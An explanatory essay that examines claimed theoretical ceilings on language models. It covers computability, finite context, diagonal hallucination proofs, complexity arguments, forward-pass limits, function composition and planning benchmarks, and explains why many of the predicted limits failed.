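A system can avoid these errors if it doesn't have to answer every question. It could run each program for a million steps, then report "stops" if the program stopped and "unknown" otherwise. Its reports would never be wrong, but they would often be unhelpful.

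Mohsin and colleagues argue that the limit matters in practice because users ask questions such as whether a loop will terminate. But most loops people write are easy to analyse, and even a hard case can have an answer. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if a certain short program that searches for a counterexample never stops. For 167 years nobody could tell whether it would stop. Ya Libnan reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the hypothesis made with Claude's help, which settles the question for that program. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't determine which individual programs a given system will fail to analyse.

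*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* (Pressler, 2016) uses the same results from computability and complexity theory to explain why programmers struggle even with good tools. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians are not subject to these limits, but most logicians reject his argument. Nobody has a method that decides every case.

### Finite memory and Turing completeness

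Theorists often describe transformers as Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation. Tomlinson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give a version of this result for chains whose steps each move only a fixed amount of information. If a Turing machine solves a problem with input length n in t steps using s cells of memory, a chain of roughly t × max(n, s) tokens can solve it too. With no cap on tokens, such chains can solve every problem that an algorithm can solve.

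These proofs let the context grow as long as the computation requires, but a real model has a fixed context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible contexts is finite, at about 10^5,000,000. Apart from random sampling, the next token depends only on the context, so a model without outside memory is a machine with finitely many states and, strictly speaking, is not Turing-complete. It cannot, for example, read two strings of unlimited length one after the other and check that they match.

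The claim is also false of a laptop, because a laptop's memory is finite too. A laptop has far more working memory than a million tokens from that vocabulary, which hold about 17 million bits, or two megabytes. People treat laptops as general-purpose computers because they can add storage when they need it. An agent can also add storage by saving notes in files.

The size of the memory matters more in practice than the fact that it is finite. If a task needs n³ tokens, a million-token window is enough only up to n = 100. Whether this limit is firm depends on whether the model can discard old text. A model that tracks five cups needs only the latest order and the next move, so it could delete earlier rows and continue as long as moves arrive.

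A model's weights are also finite in size. Mohsin and colleagues use a counting argument to show that a model with a short description cannot reproduce arbitrary functions exactly. There are only 2ᶜ strings of c bits, so a model that can be fully described in c bits can store the results of at most about c coin flips, however it is trained. This limits how many unrelated facts, such as phone numbers, a model can know without looking them up. It has little to do with reasoning, because a model that works out answers from rules doesn't have to store each one.

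### Must every language model make mistakes?

Xu and colleagues went further and argued that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. They define a language model as any program that gives an answer to every input, and a hallucination as any difference between its answers and a function f that gives the correct ones. The proof numbers the models in some family, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and numbers the possible questions. Here is an invented example with three models:

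| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer, by construction | No | Yes | No |

The bottom row reverses the entries on the diagonal (yes, no, yes). Model 0 is therefore wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on for every model on the list. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose an answer to question i that differs from the answers of models 0 through i. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question.

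Mohsin and colleagues give a version for yes-or-no questions, in which the correct answer to question k contradicts just one model. Each model must be chosen infinitely often, but their formula for choosing the model, k mod (k + 1), always equals k. Each model is therefore chosen only once, and the printed proof shows only one error per model. Choosing models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on repairs the proof, so the theorem is true.

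The theorem shows that every system fails to match some function, but that function may have nothing to do with arithmetic, medicine or anything else that people ask about. This is because the proof defines the "correct" answers based on the models' outputs, so that each model gets at least one wrong. A pocket calculator that adds perfectly also hallucinates in this sense if we choose an f for which 2 + 2 is 5. If the list contains every program that runs in polynomial time, f cannot be computed in polynomial time, since it differs from every program on the list, and it is then another artificial hard problem, like D's task.

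Xu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it applies equally to autopilot software, though there may be other good reasons for it. They also acknowledge that a model that declines to answer makes no error, and that the theorem doesn't cover models that receive information about f from outside sources, such as a database or a calculator.

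Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers defeats every language model infinitely often, but argues that the probability of an error can still be made negligible. For example, suppose that 99.9999 per cent of the questions people ask are under a million characters long. Only finitely many questions are that short, so some program answers all of them correctly, even if it is wrong on every longer one. That program might be far too large to build, so the example shows only that the diagonal argument can't rule out low error rates, not that they are achievable.

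*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the argument with a prompt asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. Any sentence the model writes is wrong. But a person asked to say a sentence they cannot say will fail too, because the request contradicts itself. As with Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, failure is not evidence about the ability to reason.

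### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn from data?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a claim that would matter much more. They say they have proved that it is computationally intractable to create systems with human-like or human-level cognition. Their abstract, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, adds that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

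They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and the human behaviour that follows them. She has to find a program of limited length that chooses appropriate behaviour more often than random choice would. The margin can be small but must shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. Her task is much easier than matching human performance, so if even her task is intractable, human-level AI seems hopeless.

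The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to determine from examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers whether some short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a good enough learning method could solve the problem by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beats a coin toss, a perfect short program exists. But a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that, given a conjecture of the same kind as P ≠ NP, Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such learning method can be fast.

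Guerzhoy objects that Perfect-vs-Chance can involve any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, so the learning method has to work on all of them, while Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program can produce, which computer scientists have long known. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are too hard to learn.

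If we replaced human behaviour with labelled photographs, the same argument would prove that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. Guerzhoy adds a simpler case, learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The proof also works there unchanged, because the only mathematical property of the distribution it uses is that a computer can sample it efficiently.

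Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings of random characters. Convolutional networks learned ImageNet well partly because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy argues that any proof of intractability would have to account for such built-in preferences, which can make a problem easy even when a blind search would be hopeless. Children also learn much of their behaviour from examples. If van Rooij and colleagues answer that children start with the right innate structure, a machine might start with it too.

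One possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can carry out cryptographic algorithms whose outputs look random to anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs. But because people have little working memory, they usually do such calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn, as Abbe and colleagues found when they trained transformers on intermediate steps. The data may even contain code for the algorithm. If the data leave out the steps and any secret key, the task may be impossible, but we would learn little about intelligence from a system's failure at it.

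Guerzhoy's objection means the theorem is not a reason to expect a limit on language models, because the theorem doesn't depend on anything specific to human thought. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like intelligence from data, and that question remains mathematically open.

### Can unlimited data fail to help?

In July 2026, the University of Cambridge announced that some problems are beyond even the most powerful AI, no matter how much data it has. The announcement was based on *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. The paper studies systems, such as ocean currents, that change over time according to an unknown rule. The algorithm receives pairs of successive states and has to work out the system's Koopman spectrum,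 roughly the set of frequencies and rates of growth or decay that make up its behaviour.

Colbrook and colleagues proved that for certain broad classes of systems, no algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every system in the class as it receives more data. One difficulty is that the algorithm cannot determine when it has enough data. A long-run average always converges, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly, so a value that has looked stable for a million steps may still change.

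Algorithms that use randomness are also limited, because their probability of converging on the right spectrum cannot exceed 50 per cent across the whole class. The Cambridge announcement shortens this to a best possible result of "50/50". The bound describes the worst case over a class of systems, so it doesn't mean that AI can only guess at such problems, and a method can still work well on a particular system. The problem becomes solvable for a whole class if the systems preserve volume as they evolve and the algorithm is given the smoothness of their rules in advance. Without that information, algorithms can still succeed by taking several limits one after another, for example by first collecting unlimited data and only then increasing the number of quantities they track.

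This in-principle limit applies to any kind of computer, but it restricts only what anyone can infer from observations when the rule is unknown. In the cups task or the Tower of Hanoi, the model is given the rules and has to apply them, so the theorem is irrelevant to whether it can.

Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why language models drift from the facts in long answers, since a small change in a prompt can produce a very different text, much as in a chaotic system. The Cambridge announcement repeats the suggestion. Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?"), correctly notes that the work does not prove that chatbot hallucinations arise this way. Colbrook and colleagues tested their methods on oscillators, fluid flows and Arctic sea ice, not on language models.

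## Why did so many predicted ceilings fail?

Limits that follow from a task itself hold for every new model. Many other claimed limits failed, including some that their supporters presented as proven. In four of the best-known cases, the claim was broader than the evidence for it.

| Claim | Date | What the evidence covers | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models must fail at tasks above a certain complexity | July 2025 | The computation in one forward pass | All language models, and agents built on them |
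| A system that spends constant computation on each token cannot really reason | 2024 | One forward pass | Any model that writes token by token |
| Transformers cannot compose functions | February 2024 | A fixed number of layers without a chain of thought | The transformer design |
| Language models cannot plan | 2022 to 2024 | The models of those years | Language models in general |

### A theorem about the cost of one pass

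In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) estimate that a language model that represents each token by d numbers performs about N² · d operations on an input of N tokens, whatever the input is about. Their Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" in response. The proof is a short appeal to the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some tasks need more steps than a given limit allows.

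The theorem compares the number of steps in the whole task with the number of operations in a single forward pass, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens. Their examples include a request to explain renewable energy and a request for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token. The model has about 3.2 billion weights and uses each for one multiplication and one addition, so sending one token through the layers takes about 6.4 billion operations. The 109 billion operations therefore cover only reading the question and choosing the first token of the answer.

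If the model then writes a 10,000-token chain of thought, it performs at least another 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many, plus those for attention to the growing text. The equation needs far fewer tokens, since a few lines of algebra give the answers 2 and 6. The input determines how much computation the model uses to read it, but not how many passes follow. In *Hallucination Stations*, a programmers' forum discussion of the paper, hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle.

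In one of the paper's main examples, multiplying two matrices, even a single pass uses more operations than the task supposedly requires. Two matrices with n rows and n columns contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least about 2n² tokens. By Sikka and Sikka's formula, one pass then takes about 4n⁴ · d operations, which is more than n³ for every n. For n = 100, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, while the Llama model performs about 130 trillion operations to process the 20,000 numbers. The model may still get the product wrong because most of those operations serve other purposes, but it doesn't have too few operations. The task also doesn't require n³ operations, since mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969.

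Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent cannot check another agent's work on such tasks, because checking would take just as long. hwayne objects that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Matrix multiplication is an example. To check whether C is the product of A and B, we can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. With twenty such checks, fewer than one wrong product in a million passes. For n = 1,000, the twenty checks take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

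Their other example of checking, the travelling salesman problem, is stronger, because nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a route is the shortest. But they get about 10¹⁷ comparisons for 20 cities by ruling out every shortcut. The 1962 method finds the shortest route through 20 cities in under half a second.

The paper briefly gives two reasons why reasoning models would not escape the limit. One is that each step still uses the same amount of computation as before. This repeats the original mistake, since the computation per step does not limit the number of steps. The other is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is true of some tasks, such as listing the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi, but it is a token-budget limit that depends on the task and the budget. The paper cites the collapse in Apple's puzzle study as evidence, but the models there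 failed with most of their budget unused.

Sikka and Sikka describe their view of reasoning models as an intuition they have yet to analyse, and they concede that several language models working together can achieve more than one model alone. This concession undermines the theorem, because if a second model can build on what the first has written, a single model can build on its own output, as it does in a chain of thought.

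The paper attracted little attention until *Wired* featured it in January 2026. In the Futurism news article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore wrote that agents have a hard ceiling they will never surpass. Web Directions, a site for designers and engineers, lists the paper among mathematical results whose qualifications were left out of popular accounts. By February, METR's software tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest agents. Those agents can run programs, but Theorem 1 is meant to cover agents too.

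### Constant computation for every token

In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the reasoning of language models "very, very primitive" because they spend the same amount of computation on every token. He used this fact more carefully than Sikka and Sikka by counting the computation for the whole answer, which he said is proportional to the number of tokens in it. He objected that this total does not depend on how hard the question is, whereas people spend more time on harder problems. When Fridman asked whether this was a fundamental flaw, LeCun agreed.

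The objection applies to a model that answers easy and hard questions at about the same length. A transformer's design doesn't require this, because the model's own output determines when it stops. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 wrote more tokens as the lists and graphs in its tests grew, which is what LeCun had asked for. But models learn how long to think during training, and they can learn it badly. In the Apple study, their chains became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed.

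In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same fact. They wrote that a model which spends the same time on every token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They explained why in a footnote. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No method can settle all such questions within a fixed time, yet the model answers all of them equally fast, so some of its answers must be wrong.

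That argument is correct for an answer given in a single pass. The footnote excludes chain of thought on the grounds that it changes the original prompt or training, but the sentence in the main text omits this exception. With the exception, the claim is a forward-pass limit, but as stated it conflicts with the proof that a transformer that writes enough tokens can carry out any polynomial-time method, including ones that count as principled reasoning by any definition.

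By 2025 LeCun was addressing chains of thought directly. He said on the Big Technology Podcast that generating extra tokens works surprisingly well to some extent but does not produce real reasoning. In his view, reasoning usually means searching through possible solutions, and language models have no mechanism for this unless a separate system picks the best of many answers. However, a model can also search within one chain, without a built-in search component, by writing down a candidate, checking it and returning to an earlier one if it fails. LeCun's criticism is partly about waste, and a built-in component might greatly reduce the computation such a search takes.

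### What Peng and colleagues proved about composition

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions that combine two facts, such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists the mother of each of n people and then the profession of each possible mother. To answer, a model has to look up John's mother in one list and her profession in the other. Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably if

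> H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits per number.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Xavier has the question, Grace has the list of mothers and Faye has the list of professions. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other, just as a single layer gathers information from all parts of the prompt at once. Grace can send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know that name, so she has to send her whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits. A single layer can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits from her part of the prompt. If that is too few, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about at least one of them.

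Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads that pass on 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that makes about 198,000 bits, so the theorem starts to apply at roughly 14,400 people. With 30,000 people and random lists, it implies an error rate of at least 19 per cent. The minimum error rate it guarantees never exceeds one third, however long the lists are. GPT-3 also has 96 layers, and with just two, the first can look up the mother and the second her profession.

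A second theorem covers chains of thought on problems that apply a function many times in a row, such as finding someone's mother's mother's mother. It shows that the number of steps a single layer must write grows at least as fast as the square root of n/(Hdp). The proof uses a problem with about that many repetitions, and a chain that records one result per repetition is long enough to solve it. The theorem therefore shows that long problems need long chains. This is a token-budget limit, although the paper presents it as a limitation of chains of thought.

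A third theorem covers models with any fixed number of layers. Like the TC0 bound, it relies on an unproven conjecture and does not cover models that write intermediate steps. If the conjecture is true, the theorem's models cannot solve some tasks on large enough inputs, including graph reachability, which means deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. GPT-5.2 later failed this task on larger graphs without reasoning but handled it almost perfectly with reasoning. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because reasoning models write intermediate steps.

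Peng and colleagues claim more in their introduction than their theorems show. They say they prove that language models cannot compose functions reliably, and they call this an inherent weakness of the transformer. In their closing discussion, they explain that the main result breaks down with several layers, that the error rate it guarantees is above zero but below one, and that the other results need unproven conjectures and inputs larger than some unknown size. They describe such results as "mere warnings". With these caveats, the results did not support a prediction that the next generation of models must fail at two-step questions.

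In December 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu removed the need for a conjecture in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain composition of L functions unless its width grows with the length of the input. However, the theorem applies only to extraordinarily long inputs, such as prompts of more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens for two layers with GPT-3's width. They also showed that one extra layer is enough to solve the task, as is a single layer with a chain of L steps.

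Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025) reported this work as suggesting a hard limit on language models. It said the December proof showed that some compositional problems will always be beyond transformers, but didn't mention that the same paper solves its problem with a short chain of thought. The article discusses chains of thought elsewhere and quotes Haotian Ye, who had proved that they extend what transformers can compute. Ye cautioned that real models might still fail to learn what the theory allows. But the article concludes that chains only extend "more sophisticated pattern matching", which none of these theorems shows.

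Quanta also wrote that for any given system, some compositional tasks are too complex, a sentence that the website Mind Matters reprinted. This is true, but it also applies to ordinary computers such as laptops. Peng similarly told Quanta that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that it fails again if the problems are made larger too.

### Can language models plan?

The planning claim rests mainly on experiments. A planning task specifies a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the solution is a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing GPT-3 on such tasks in 2022, when most claims about reasoning in language models were still anecdotal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that on their own, the models "can't plan even in a simple common sense domain".

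GPT-4 later solved about 30 per cent of tasks in Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple also used. To check whether this was planning or recall, Kambhampati's group replaced the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program (Kambhampati, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*). In the version that Kambhampati and colleagues report, GPT-4 went from 210 correct plans out of 600 to one, and Claude 3 Opus from 356 to none. Kambhampati concluded that language models do not plan but perform "universal approximate retrieval", piecing together plans from similar text in their training data.

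This claim was well supported for the models of 2023 and early 2024, and it corrected several papers that had credited those models with planning. The group's tests were also precise enough that later models could pass or fail them. The claim was wrong when extended to language models in general, though Kambhampati and colleagues did qualify it. They saw no reason to expect models to correct their own plans "unless" developers trained them on corrections as well as correct answers. Reinforcement learning on a model's own chains gives it roughly that kind of practice.

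In September 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) called its results "a quantum improvement", though still far from a perfect score. The title treats o1, a large reasoning model (LRM), as a possible exception to the rule that language models can't plan.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the most thorough test since then in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocks World tasks in the older PlanBench set have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of each task, random strings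 replaced all the names.

| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner, on ordinary tasks and nearly matched it on disguised ones. Its lead depends on the mix of tasks, because each system did better in four domains. Gemini solved 44 Childsnack tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 Rovers tasks to the planner's 31. It was also behind in Sokoban, a box-pushing game in which a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

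Recognising familiar domains behind the new names does not explain why Gemini did so well. Its reasoning often identified the original domain from the structure alone, for example Sokoban from a grid with things to push, but only in four of the eight domains. The new names caused a net loss of seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves, but they do not show that language models are a sensible way to plan. Conventional planners often need only seconds on one processor core, while the models require large clusters of graphics chips. On disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan. They report that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan,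 which is harder.

### What the proofs of 2026 refute

On the Big Technology Podcast, LeCun said that language models can retrieve existing solutions but cannot find new solutions to new problems. A single clear exception refutes this claim, and AI produced two in November 2026 by proving that VP differs from VNP and that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody had solved either problem before, so there was no solution to retrieve. The models could draw on existing ideas and techniques, as mathematicians also do, but they combined them into proofs that nobody had found, which LeCun said they could not do.

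The proofs also count against the general form of the constant-computation argument. Any definition of "principled reasoning" must include proving a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades, and a model that produces one token at a time, with a constant amount of computation per token, can help do that.

These results do not refute the forward-pass limits, because the models did not write the proofs in a single pass. They also do not affect in-principle limits. The proof of the VP result, for example, is a finite text about how hard the permanent is to compute for square tables of every size, and it does not make the permanent easier to compute. Computing the permanent of an arbitrary table with 100 rows still takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps by any known general method, whether a person, a program or a language model does the work.

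A famous proof also shows little about reliability. It shows that a system succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts failed or how often the system makes mistakes in routine work. It may not show what the model can do alone either, since the Riemann proof involved a mathematician, and a program such as Lean can catch errors that a model would miss by itself. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement in 2024, in which a language model proposes solutions and a reliable external checker accepts or rejects them, and that recommendation has held up well.

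### Other explanations for the failed predictions

One explanation for these failures is that people mistook a limit on one forward pass, or on the number of tokens, for a limit on any trained system. This explanation fits Sikka and Sikka's theorem almost perfectly, and also the claim about constant computation once chains of thought are set aside. With function composition, the mistake is mainly in the paper's introduction and the press coverage, since the theorems state their conditions. The explanation fits the planning claim least well, because Kambhampati and colleagues used the constant-time argument as support, but their main evidence was that models failed.

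Better training explains more of the progress in planning. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that asking earlier models to write out their steps hardly helped, so extra tokens alone weren't enough for those models. The three Gemini models that Corrêa and colleagues tested all reason before answering, yet version 2.5 solved 161 ordinary tasks and version 3.1 solved 245, so a change from answering at once to writing a chain can't explain the improvement. Larger size or better design may have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from those of training.

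The two explanations are compatible, since training explains why a particular score rose when it did, and the confusion about limits explains why some people believed it could not rise. A researcher who describes a failure as a learned-behaviour limit expects that training may remove it, whereas one who derives it from the computation each token takes expects it to be permanent. Training also relies on the long chain for extra serial steps, because no amount of training could make a fixed stack of layers do unlimited serial work in one pass.

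Added tools are a weaker explanation for the failed ceilings in planning, since Corrêa and colleagues allowed none. How much tools help also varies between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models in a pipeline that uses PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of them with disguised names, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without the pipeline. GPT-5-mini rose from 77 to 92 per cent with it. GPT-5.4 also did much better with it, solving every task in three of the four sets. Whether language models seem to need a planning tool could therefore depend on which model was tested.

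Some ceiling claims are worded so loosely that it is hard to tell whether they failed. "Language models cannot plan" may still be true if "language model" means a system trained only to predict text and excludes reasoning models. LeCun likewise said that language models "in their purest form" cannot invent new things, and that a future AI able to do so might use one as a component. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that the transformer's design makes exact calculation impossible, and that scale, training data and prompting are not to blame. It cites Claude Sonnet 4's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. However, its limitations section similarly restricts the analysis to models without tools or explicit help with reasoning.

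Zhang deserves credit for stating that restriction, as do LeCun and Valmeekam and colleagues for distinguishing between kinds of systems. But a claim about models that almost nobody still uses for hard problems matters much less than a claim about AI in general. Loose wording therefore explains why arguments continue after the evidence has come in, but not why the predictions failed, because the clearest failure, on planning, was established by tests that anyone could repeat.

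The last explanation is that people remember failed predictions and forget the others. These four claims are not a fair sample, because they are famous partly for being contradicted by later models or exaggerated by newspapers. GPT-5.2 fell to chance on long lists without reasoning, much as theorists would have expected, but that result made no headlines. Critics also made correct predictions that optimists denied at the time. In 2023 researchers published claims that language models could already plan, but Kambhampati's tests showed that GPT-4 mostly could not.

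Cases selected this way can't be used to calculate how often ceiling claims fail. The selection doesn't weaken the diagnosis of an individual claim, because the error in Sikka and Sikka's comparison would be there even if every other prediction had come true. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to collect ceiling claims and record the model, token budget and tools for each before the outcomes were known.
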